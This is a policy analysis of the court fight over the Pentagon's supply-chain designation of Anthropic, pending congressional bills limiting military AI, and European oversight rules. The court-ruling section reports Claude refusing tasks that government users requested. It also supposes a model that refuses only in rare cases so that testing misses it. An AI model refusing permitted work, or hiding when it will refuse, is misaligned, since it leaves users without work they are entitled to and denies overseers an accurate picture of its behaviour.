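The court then asked for more written argument. On 4 June, Anthropic told the judges that it had received the government's decision on its request for reconsideration. Later that month, the judges combined the case with a second petition, No. 26-1162, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The second petition apparently challenged Hegseth's refusal to reverse his decision. On 25 September, the court rejected both petitions by two votes to one.

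Katsas, who wrote for the majority, focused on the word "manipulate". It can suggest dishonesty, as when an accountant manipulates figures, or simply mean handling or controlling something, as when a surgeon manipulates a joint. Section 4713 uses the word twice, once for what a person does to a product and once for the effect on how the product works. Katsas held that neither use requires a bad motive. Anthropic's training of Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulating its design and operation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On this reading, it does not matter whether a supplier adds a restriction to protect civilians or to help an enemy.

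The majority accepted that Lin could reasonably find no hostile intent. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, which points more clearly to hostility. The two courts therefore disagree little about what the statutes require, since they were applying different texts.

The evidence of danger came mainly from Claude's refusals. The opinion cited model restrictions that had stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested, and the dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred an overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as reasoning that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably fear that a defence system supported by Claude would "fail to engage".

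This part of the opinion has some technical merit, because trained refusals work even on a network the developer cannot reach. But the evidence of refusals is limited. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited. In the California case, the one refusal problem the government kept raising was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and it did not involve Claude Gov. Katsas's view that Anthropic could enforce its limits through training also conflicts with Lin's finding that the limits were purely contractual.

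Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models that shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. The most plausible version of this fear is a model that refuses only in rare circumstances, because that would be harder to catch in testing. A model trained to refuse targeting work openly would probably fail the Pentagon's tests before deployment.

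Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon could have used a milder measure, such as ending its contract. The majority replied that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have damaged the company's reputation just as much. It noted that investors reportedly valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion, far more than before the ban. It also accepted that Hegseth could prefer a clean break to a slow review of every system that used Claude.

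### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the majority had read the word "manipulate" in isolation. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. "Otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so in her view it covers only deceptive or subversive manipulation. She wrote that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and that Anthropic was an American company that had built its safety restrictions openly.

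She worried that any contractor insisting on a lawful restriction the secretary dislikes would now have to give way or risk being labelled a national security threat. National Law Review extends the point to standard features of commercial software. A company that can cut off a customer for not paying might "deny" the government access, and one that sends out updates might "manipulate" its product.

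A secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are unavailable. These requirements formally limit the power, as the majority's defenders can point out. But the majority deferred to Hegseth on both findings, so the requirements may not stop a secretary who is determined to use it.

The majority's definition has become so wide that it would seem to fit OpenAI at least as well as Anthropic. Under its contract, OpenAI runs its own classifiers, which gives it more power over a working military system than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. Yet the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms on the same day it banned Anthropic.

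### Did the Pentagon punish speech?

The two courts disagree much more sharply about the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy on AI safety.

Both courts argued from the history of the relationship. Lin observed that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's restrictions for two years, so the restrictions alone could not explain the penalties. Katsas observed that it had also tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years, so that could not explain them either. Both arguments are sound but limited, because in early 2026 the company refused a new demand and publicly criticised the government over it at almost the same time, and the earlier history cannot show which of these led to the penalties.

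The ultimatum of 24 February supports the majority. Hegseth tied the designation to the contract term and, as far as Heck's account shows, did not ask Anthropic to stop talking to the press. The wording of the announcements and Michael's memo supports Lin, because officials who cared only about the term had no need to mention the company's rhetoric. Her case is strongest for the ban on all commercial dealings. Stopping a supermarket's cloud provider from hosting Claude did not improve reliability, so punishment is the natural explanation. The Section 4713 designation is narrower, and a secretary who only wanted Claude out of military systems might well have issued it.

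The courts also interpreted the continued negotiations differently. The majority concluded that the Pentagon was not retaliating, since it kept trying to do business with a critic. Lin thought the government might have been willing to make a quiet deal after punishing the company in public. Michael's email of 4 March is hard to reconcile with either account of the security risk, because he had described Anthropic two days earlier as an "unacceptable national security threat", and new contract language would not stop a real saboteur.

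On due process, the majority held that a hearing after the designation was enough because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. It found that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and given it a chance to object. Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months, which suggests the danger was not very urgent. The Pentagon could reply that replacing software takes time even when the reason is urgent.

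Anthropic's petition for rehearing quotes the majority as finding that earlier notice "would not have affected" the decision. That is probably true of Hegseth, who had announced on 27 February that his decision was final. As a general rule, though, that reasoning would help the officials who least deserve it, because a secretary who made up his mind in advance could skip the hearing by arguing that nothing said there would change it. Lin rejected the same argument and thought Hegseth might have reconsidered if he had received more complete information.

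### What each ruling allows

Both judgments can stand because they concern different government actions, and neither court has to follow the other. Lin had no power to review the Section 4713 designation, and the D.C. Circuit did not review the president's order or the Section 3252 designation.

| Government action | Original effect | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The president's order of 27 February | Every agency had to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin barred the agencies that had acted on it from enforcing it |
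| Hegseth's order to contractors the same day | Military contractors could have no commercial dealings with Anthropic | Lin struck it down |
| Section 3252 designation | Excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's national security systems | Lin set it aside |
| Section 4713 designation | Excludes Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems and from contractors' Pentagon work | In force |

Press accounts have sometimes confused these measures. When the D.C. Circuit refused the stay in April, MeriTalk reported that the decision left in place "at least part" of the designation. In May, Bloomberg Government was still describing a ban on government use, although Lin had blocked the government-wide order two months before. The D.C. Circuit's refusal left the Section 4713 designation in effect while the case continued, but it could not revive anything Lin had blocked.

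Sources also disagree about whether the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's existing contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says it did so after the designation, but the government argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. Lin attributed this to her injunction.

The Department of Agriculture may buy Claude, or decline to for ordinary reasons such as price. An aircraft manufacturer may use Claude to design an airliner, but not to fulfil a Pentagon contract for a fighter once that contract includes a clause banning it. The ruling does not itself change contracts. The Pentagon enforces the ban through a standard procurement clause, contract modifications and requests that suppliers certify they do not use Anthropic's products.

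The clause forbids use "as part of the performance of the contract", but it is unclear how much that covers. It could be read to cover an accounting program that includes Claude if a contractor uses it for all its work. National Law Review expects some contractors to remove Anthropic's products entirely to avoid the question. If many do, the narrow designation will have part of the effect Hegseth sought with his unlawful boycott.

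The Pentagon itself may not have stopped using Anthropic's models entirely. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and briefed several agencies on it. The court found that the White House had "productive and constructive" talks with Amodei about Mythos that month. Lin cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy the model while the Section 4713 designation was in force. If those reports are right, at least one part of the department considered Mythos worth the supposed risk.

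The government had appealed against Lin's preliminary injunction in April, but both sides asked the appeals court for the western states to wait for the D.C. Circuit to rule. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was also likely to appeal against her final judgment. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*, written after the September ruling, describes her injunction as permanent and reports no further action in the case.

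### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had misread the statute, that Hegseth had bypassed the notice Section 4713 requires, that the ruling conflicted with the circuit's own decisions on due process, and that the judges had ignored direct evidence of retaliation. According to The Vanguard USA, Anthropic claims in the petition that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

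The due process objection may be the most useful to Anthropic, because full courts rehear cases partly to keep their own decisions consistent. A different panel had ruled in Hesai's favour five weeks before the majority ruled against Anthropic, holding that the government needed a particular reason for urgency before it could skip advance notice. The full court would have to decide whether Hegseth had such a reason or had only declared one.

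Anthropic has had much more outside support than the government. Those who filed briefs on its side before the panel ruled included former military service secretaries, 149 former judges, civil liberties organisations, technology trade associations, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Some of them have little commercial reason to help Anthropic, but their support does not show that it is right about the statute.

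On 20 October former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI and conforms to Catholic teaching, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026).

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with President Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government before the panel. After Lin's ruling, AFPI published his view that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but it does not explain why the Pentagon also needed to designate the company,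 which had offered to leave.

In November, a Trump-aligned think tank also opposed a rehearing and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Those warnings could support either side. If the models are as dangerous as Anthropic believes, there is more reason for the government to want control over its suppliers and for the public to want limits on the government.

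On 18 November, the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing, telling the court that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). That claim is hard to accept while law firms are warning ordinary software companies that the ruling could affect them, though the Pentagon has not yet used it against anyone else.

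In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November. A rehearing would not by itself lift the ban, because the Section 4713 designation would continue to apply unless the full court suspended it or ruled for Anthropic.

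## What limits has Congress proposed to write into law?

Congress could decide by statute whether the Pentagon may use an AI model to watch Americans or to direct a weapon, two questions that neither court in the Anthropic case decided. In June and July 2026, members of Congress introduced at least five bills on military AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee drew heavily on two of them in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027. None of these proposals appeared to have become law by late November.

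### The Senate committee's draft

The main limits are in two sections of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), one on autonomous weapons and the purchase of AI, the other on human oversight of the use of force. Most of the wording comes from Democrats. The Arms Control Association reports that the text largely follows a bill by Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, and Chris Coons, and includes substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted this wording into the base text, so the limits did not depend on a contested amendment.

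| Provision | New duty or existing policy | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Existing policy, which would become law | Officials who review weapons; Congress |
| "Ultimate human responsibility" over force | New legal term for a principle the Pentagon already accepts | Commanders' superiors; Congress |
| Supervision, shut-off and a fallback to manual control | Partly existing, since operators must already be able to turn a weapon's functions off | Reviewers and testers, before use |
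| Records of how a system selected its targets | Largely new | Investigators and inspectors general, after a strike |
| Realistic testing against adaptive opponents | Existing standard, with a new legal role for the Pentagon's test office | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation |
| Repository of failures and near misses | New | The Pentagon, if units report; Congress |
| No AI decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | New ban, stronger than the policy Congress adopted for 2025 | The chain of command; Congress |
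| "Maximize uses" of autonomy and AI | New in law, but already Hegseth's policy | Nobody, in practice |

Writing the human judgement standard into law would stop a defence secretary from deleting it when he revises Directive 3000.09, but would not settle what the standard means.

Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, defines "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability of a commander or operator to understand a weapon's operational context, to supervise it and stop its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. But the bill requires the ability to stop the weapon's use of force only "when appropriate given system design". The Pentagon could argue that a shut-off is inappropriate for a missile designed to fly out of radio range, since nobody could stop it after launch. The bill's design requirements also apply only "to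 the maximum extent practicable".

The records required by Kelly's bill may be its most useful part. After a strike like the one on the school in Minab, investigators would want to know what the software recommended, what data it used and what the officer did next. The bill requires enough detail to reconstruct all three. That would be harder for a language model than for a simple program, because the model's written explanation may not accurately describe how it produced its recommendation.

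Kelly bases his incident repository on aviation safety, where pilots report near misses so others can learn from them. Units would have to report any case where an AI system selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired. The requirement would cover software that only recommends targets, and would produce the error figures missing from public accounts of Maven. Congress would receive the trends in classified briefings twice a year. The repository's weakness is that it depends on units reporting their own mistakes.

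The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Coons and Reed, includes an instruction to maximise the use of AI and pairs it with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". A commander who distrusts a model would not break the law by leaving it switched off, but officials could cite the instruction against a programme manager who wanted another six months of testing.

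The Pentagon itself would do most of the enforcement. The Coons–Reed bill gives nobody a right to sue, and a person whom a model had profiled would probably never find out. However, if Congress made a use illegal, every supplier could refuse to support it without renegotiating its contract, because a company that accepted "any lawful use" agreed to support only lawful uses.

### Who would review new weapons

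The Arms Control Association describes the committee's text as codifying the existing review process. The Coons–Reed bill would change that process considerably by having the under secretary for research and engineering alone, instead of three senior officials, approve each weapon at both stages. At the second stage, the under secretary would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The current under secretary is Emil Michael, who wrote the case against Anthropic. His office also promotes new technology, so the bill would make the review less independent than it is now.

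In return, the bill would extend the review from weapons to any "artificial intelligence capability", and an approval would last three years. If the Army wanted a language model to rank buildings for an officer to attack, the directive would probably exempt the model because it is not a weapon, but the bill would seem to require approval. But Coons and Reed also copied the directive's exemption for "systems that are not weapon systems". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that this still exempts the model, and Reed's committee could answer that such a reading would leave the new review with almost nothing to cover.

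The bill's explanation of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is also disappointing. It puts a weapon at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to life, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. These are levels of risk, and the bill does not specify how much more judgment an operator must exercise at Level 2. Level 2 does have a consequence for AI software, because the Pentagon's privacy director must assess any system that uses data protected by the Privacy Act or whose failure would severely damage its mission.

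Under the only waiver, the under secretary may "temporarily waive" an updated legal review "for longer than one year" during a conflict or for a compelling national interest. The drafters may have meant "no longer than", since the wording sets no upper limit.

A separate exception covers weapons that no human continuously monitors. The defence secretary could exempt such a weapon if he found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, notified the four congressional defence committees and received no objection from any of them within 30 days. A single committee could therefore block an exemption, which is more control than Congress now has over any AI system. This power may be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overrule an executive decision without passing a law. A president might therefore treat a committee's objection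 as advice.

### Bans on surveillance

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the Senate draft as a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. The Coons–Reed version would require the Pentagon to get a warrant based on probable cause of a crime, "regardless of the origin of the data used". This requirement appears to cover, for example, a million profiles built from purchased phone location data.

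But the sentence ends with an exception for "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". Pentagon lawyers could argue that profiles built from purchased data are lawful and therefore exempt. On that reading, the ban would have the same weakness as a contract that allows any lawful use. A judge might reject that argument because it would make the warrant requirement nearly pointless, but only if someone brought a case.

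Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* is much more specific. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to track or infer the location of anyone in the United States, including with data from brokers, unless a judge authorised it for that individual or the law required it. The Pentagon also could not use AI to obtain Americans' personal data from brokers, or to profile people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. The bans apply to the "outcome" of a use as well as its purpose. An analyst who used AI to look for foreign agents and ended up tracking thousands of Americans would therefore breach them, whereas OpenAI's contract prohibits only deliberate tracking.

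Some of Schiff's bans probably go too far. One forbids using AI to infer anyone's religion, ethnicity or political identity, with no exception for foreigners abroad. That might stop an intelligence analyst from asking a model whether a fighter in Iraq belonged to a Sunni or a Shia militia.

The exceptions in Schiff's bill also seem to undo much of its protection. The bill exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from several of its parts, including the section on surveillance. A model that runs in a data centre and profiles people is not a weapon system, so the Pentagon could argue that the bans do not apply to it. Schiff can hardly have intended this, because surveillance software is almost never part of a weapon.

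The Arms Control Association considers the committee's text less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals, including one by Elissa Slotkin of Michigan. The committee's text is less specific than Schiff's bill but not Kelly's, which has no surveillance clause.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, which reached the Senate on 2 June (U.S. Senate, 2026), would instead regulate a broad class of "high-consequence" uses. These include intelligence support for lethal targeting, decision support in urgent operations and surveillance inside the United States. The bill would therefore cover target lists as well as weapons, but it relies on the defence secretary to designate the uses.

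### Nuclear weapons

The committee's ban covers only the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Gillibrand would also forbid using AI to target nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. The difference matters because planners choose many targets long before a crisis, and a president under attack may have only minutes to pick from the options they prepared. If an AI model had shaped those options, a human would still give the order but might have little time to question the choices offered.

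Schiff's wording is wider still. It would forbid removing a human from the steps critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions, including those on nuclear weapons. The ban would cover an AI system that judged on its own whether missiles were approaching. The wording is close to the promise the Biden administration made in 2022.

| Bill | Surveillance in the United States | Nuclear weapons | Waivers and exceptions |
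|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee | Bans monitoring and profiling, in less detail than Schiff | Bans AI decisions to launch or detonate; allows AI in targeting | Largely tracks Coons and Reed |
| Coons and Reed | Requires a warrant, but exempts activities that follow other law | Bans AI decisions to launch | Legal review can be waived; unsupervised weapons can be exempted after notice to Congress |
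| Schiff | Requires an individual court order to track location; bans the use of AI to buy Americans' data | Keeps a human in the steps that inform and carry out a decision | No waiver; exempts cyber tools, some missile defences and systems that are not weapons |
| Kelly and Subramanyam | None | None | No waiver, but many duties apply only as far as practicable |
| Gillibrand | Lists it as a "high-consequence" use | Bans AI in targeting | The secretary designates the uses that count |

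### The House bill

The House version, H.R. 8800, does more to speed up the use of AI. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes a rapid-deployment framework that would speed up AI models' security approval and their arrival on the Pentagon's shared platforms. This fits Hegseth's wish to have the newest models within 30 days of release. It could conflict with the Senate's plan, which might require an under secretary to verify a model before anyone used it.

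The House draft would also set up a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development and procurement through to operation. A security flaw in GenAI.mil would therefore count even if it never affected a weapon. The Senate's repository focuses on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The two provisions overlap and neither forbids any use of AI, so they should be among the easier ones to combine. Field finds the House generally friendlier to industry this year and the Senate sometimes more rigid, but the House draft also contains one of the boldest proposals in either chamber, which would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning.

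In July Representative Don Beyer introduced a separate bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*. It would require "appropriate levels of human command responsibility" for autonomous weapons and AI-enabled systems. Beyer's phrase differs slightly from the Pentagon's "human judgment" and from Kelly's "ultimate human responsibility". If Congress enacted more than one of these phrases, lawyers would have to work out whether they were meant to differ.

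### What the bills would do for suppliers

The Coons–Reed, Kelly and Schiff bills neither protect a supplier that keeps usage limits nor forbid such limits. They also leave Section 4713 unchanged, so the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate" would still apply. Even if the Coons–Reed bill became law, the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

If Congress closed the gaps that Anthropic sees in surveillance law, though, the company and the Pentagon would have less to argue about. The company's clause would mostly repeat the law, so the Pentagon would lose little by accepting it. Coons and Reed's wording has too many exceptions for either side to expect this result.

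Some provisions could affect suppliers or their staff indirectly. Schiff's bill would update whistleblower procedures for people who develop or use AI for military purposes. It refers to the statute that protects contractors' employees, so an engineer at an AI company might be able to report a forbidden use to oversight officials. The Senate committee's bill has sections on competition in AI procurement, alternative models for the Pentagon's generative AI platform, and reporting about "other transaction" agreements. More competition would probably weaken any one supplier's bargaining position, because the Pentagon could replace it more easily. Better reporting could help Congress find out what suppliers have agreed to.

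Draft legislation also addresses the Pentagon's worry about hidden faults in replacement models. One proposal before the U.S. Congress would require notice of certain incidents, including unauthorised autonomous action and abilities related to chemical or biological weapons, if nobody had already disclosed the behaviour to the Pentagon. This deals with secret defects more directly than a supply chain designation does, and would treat an openly stated usage policy quite differently from a concealed one.

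### The case for leaving the rules in policy

Opponents of statutory limits can argue that reviews take time the United States does not have. The Senate Appropriations Committee, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, warned of "increasingly aligned adversaries", including China and Russia. It also criticised delays in procuring innovative technologies and applying lessons from modern battlefields. These criticisms support the opponents' argument, although the committee was not objecting to limits on AI.

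If 300 of the Pentagon's AI projects needed both of the Coons–Reed bill's verifications within three years, the under secretary's office would have to complete 200 verifications a year, or about four a week. With that workload, officials would either delay useful software or start approving it without much scrutiny. The bill applies the same review to both levels, but Congress could avoid this problem by requiring the full review only at Level 2.

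The argument about China is strongest against the clause in Schiff's bill that would bar a drone, after it loses communications, from selecting and attacking targets an operator had not already chosen. One of the main reasons for wanting autonomous drones is that they can keep working when jamming cuts their communications. In a war over Taiwan, jammed American drones might have to stop searching for new targets while Chinese drones continued. The bill would also require the Pentagon to "immediately cease all use" of any existing system it could not certify as compliant, with no waiver for a war in progress.

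Those are good reasons to change Schiff's bill, but not arguments against every statute. Coons and Reed would allow the same drone once officials had reviewed and tested it. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons would not slow the drone down. A ban on profiling Americans without suspicion would not either, although it might make it harder to search for Chinese agents inside the United States. Testing against an enemy that adapts should also help the armed forces, because a weapon that fails when jammed gives them no advantage.

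The argument that limits should stay flexible is harder to answer. A secretary can correct a directive in a week, but Congress may take years to correct a statute. That is a danger because the drafts contain a waiver with no upper limit and a surveillance ban that may exempt surveillance software. Officials who work with the technology every day might have noticed these flaws.

Supporters of legislation can reply that the defence act gives Congress a chance to fix its mistakes every year. They can also choose which subjects to put into law. Detailed testing rules may soon be out of date, but the reasons for having a person decide on nuclear war will still apply as models change. Leaving limits to policy also means a president can remove them without a vote, as President Trump did with the limits of 2024. A sensible division would put a few firm bans in statute and leave most technical standards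 in policy, with a duty to publish any changes. Schiff's bill does something similar with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, referring to them as they stood on 1 January 2025 and requiring 30 days' public notice before a revision takes effect.

### Where the defence bill stands

The House committee approved its bill on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, with its senior Democrat, Adam Smith, in favour. The Senate committee followed about a week later by 18 votes to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The full House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, with six Democrats voting for it and seven Republicans against, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

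The Senate had already voted on 14 July on whether to begin debate, but the 50 to 46 result fell short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats voted against, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the bill's overall cost. Neither reason concerned the bill's AI limits, which senior Democrats had written. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records another motion on 27 July to take up the bill.

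In mid-November the Senate had still not taken up its bill, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise between the two versions. No final text appears to have been published by the end of November. The Senate does not have to pass its own version first, because both chambers can vote on a compromise as a new bill, as they have in several recent years. Both existing bills expire on 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins. The president has some reason to sign a compromise, since the House bill would formally rename the Pentagon the Department of War and the Senate draft has a section on the same change.

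Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, so they could wait and write a stricter bill next year instead of accepting a compromise now. If the party follows its usual practice of making the senior Democrat on each panel its chairman, Reed would lead the Senate Armed Services Committee and Coons the panel that writes the defence spending bill. With their committees' support, they could subpoena the eight classified agreements that Warren could only request. But a stricter law would still need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome Republican opposition, and Trump could veto it.

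## How do other democracies and international agreements set limits?

Congress is debating what the law should forbid the Pentagon to do with AI. The European Union passed a much broader AI law in 2024, but it does not cover member states' armed forces. Limits on military AI in Europe therefore come mostly from human rights law, the law of war and national parliaments, whose powers vary widely between countries.

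### What the European agreements leave out

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of the type of organisation involved. A contractor that runs targeting software for the French army is exempt, and so is the army. Legislators reasoned in the preamble that national security is the responsibility of member states, and that international law is a better framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

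The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. If a company sells the same system to an army and a hospital, the Act covers it. The Act also applies once a police force uses an army's software. The exemption mentions only AI systems, and developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, such as documenting how they trained and tested a model. OpenAI or its French competitor Mistral would still have these duties for a model it sells to the public, even if an army also uses it, but they do not restrict what the army asks the model to do.

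The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. Britain, the EU and the United States signed it. The convention excludes defence: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." A country also need not apply it to national security activities, on the understanding that the country respects international law, human rights and its own democratic institutions.

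Older European rules on surveillance still apply. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* that a state may intercept communications in bulk only with independent approval at the start and safeguards at every later stage, including when analysts search the material. The British system failed partly because a minister had approved the warrants. In 2020, the EU's top court held that EU privacy law applies when a state makes phone companies hand over customer data in bulk to its security agencies. A supplier can therefore have duties under EU law even when its government customer is exempt. This is one reason Microsoft worried about the Israeli recordings on its Dutch servers.

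Britain, Germany, France and the Netherlands must also follow the 1977 treaty on armed conflict that the United States has not ratified. It requires a legal review of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Lawyers could fairly call targeting software part of a new method, so the case for reviewing it is stronger under the treaty than under the Pentagon's rules.

The EU also sets a limit through its European Defence Fund, which cannot pay to develop lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without the possibility of meaningful human control over choosing and attacking targets. A member state can still build such a weapon with its own money.

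### Britain: detailed rules and no vote

The British defence ministry's June 2022 policy on AI does not rule out AI in weapons, but requires "context-appropriate human involvement" when a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. Like the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase does not specify how much involvement is required.

In November 2024 the ministry published more detailed instructions, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936). Each defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. The instructions apply to AI used for planning and administration as well as weapons, so they cover decision-support systems that Directive 3000.09 mostly leaves out. But they have the same weakness as the American directive, because ministers can change them without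 asking Parliament.

Parliament has mainly used inquiries to influence the policy. A House of Lords committee spent most of 2023 examining AI in weapon systems. In its report, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, since it is hard to make policy for an undefined category. The government declined, partly out of concern that a definition might prejudice international talks. The House of Commons Defence Committee, in a January 2025 report, was more concerned that the ministry was adopting AI too slowly. Ministers have to reply to such reports but do not have to follow the recommendations.

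No British law requires a vote in Parliament before the government sends forces into combat or gives them an AI system. Prime ministers have sometimes asked for a vote on military action, and in 2013 David Cameron kept Britain out of strikes on Syria after losing one. In 2018 Theresa May ordered British forces to join strikes there without asking for a vote first. The House of Commons approves the defence budget in large totals, so a licence for a language model would not normally get its own vote.

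British law is stricter than American law on data that intelligence agencies buy. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the British intelligence services, need a warrant to keep and examine a "bulk personal dataset", a collection of records mostly about people of no intelligence interest, even if they bought it on the open market. A minister issues the warrant, and a senior judge must approve it. Parliament relaxed the rules in 2024 for data that people would hardly expect to stay private, but records of a million people's movements would be hard to fit into that category.

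But the judge can approve the use of a dataset without grounds to suspect each person in it, so a warrant could authorise mass profiling. These warrants also do not apply to the defence ministry's own intelligence staff.

Britain has published little about whether suppliers may set their own limits. In September 2025 the defence ministry announced a partnership with Palantir, the maker of Maven, to speed up planning and targeting. The partnership is worth up to £750 million over five years, and the announcement did not mention any uses that Palantir could forbid.

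### Germany: votes on troops and contracts

Germany gives its parliament, the Bundestag, more direct control. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the Bundestag's consent to send armed forces on missions abroad. Under a 2005 law, the government must specify in its request the mission's area, duration, cost, military capabilities and maximum number of soldiers. Members can accept or reject the request but not amend it, and they can later withdraw their consent. A party that distrusted AI targeting could demand that the government rule it out before the vote. But the law does not require the government to mention software, and the government could describe the capabilities in very general terms.

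The Bundestag's budget committee must also approve defence contracts worth more than €25 million, which lets it delay or block a military technology. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, then part of the government, refused to support arming the military's Heron TP drones because they wanted more debate about remote killing. The committee did not approve the missiles until April 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

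Under the same rule, the committee would probably have had to vote on each of the Pentagon's four AI awards in 2025, which were worth up to $200 million each. No congressional committee had to approve them individually. But software often costs too little to reach the threshold, and the committee can approve the purchase of a general-purpose model without deciding how officers will use it. The rule also doesn't cover purchases by international bodies. NATO bought its own version of Maven from Palantir in 2025, so German officers at the alliance's headquarters can use the system without a German contract for the committee to examine.

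Germany's Constitutional Court has placed firmer limits on surveillance. In 2020 it ruled that the foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy of foreigners abroad, whom the American Fourth Amendment mostly does not protect. In 2023 it struck down police data-analysis laws in two states. One of them, Hesse, was using Palantir software to find connections between people across separate databases. The court held that analyzing the data was a separate intrusion from collecting it, and needed a legal basis specific enough to justify that intrusion.

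American courts have not gone that far. The German ruling concerned the police, but the right it was based on binds every German authority. A military intelligence unit that wanted to use a language model to profile a million residents would therefore struggle to rely on a general power to handle data.

Germany has limited suppliers' control partly through technology. In May 2025 the company that runs the armed forces' computer systems agreed to buy a Google cloud platform for its own data centres, with no connection to Google's network. Google would find it very hard to detect misuse or suspend the service, regardless of its usage policy. This gives Germany much of what Israel reportedly sought through contract terms, although Google could still withhold updates.

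### France and its own supplier

The French president can order military action without a prior vote. The government must inform parliament within three days and needs its approval to continue beyond four months. By then, many important targeting decisions have already been made.

France's defence minister, Florence Parly, said in 2019 that France would not leave life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine. Two years later the ministry's ethics committee distinguished fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it wanted France to reject, from partly autonomous ones that stay under human command. This distinction allows a drone to find its own targets within limits an officer has set, much as the American directive does.

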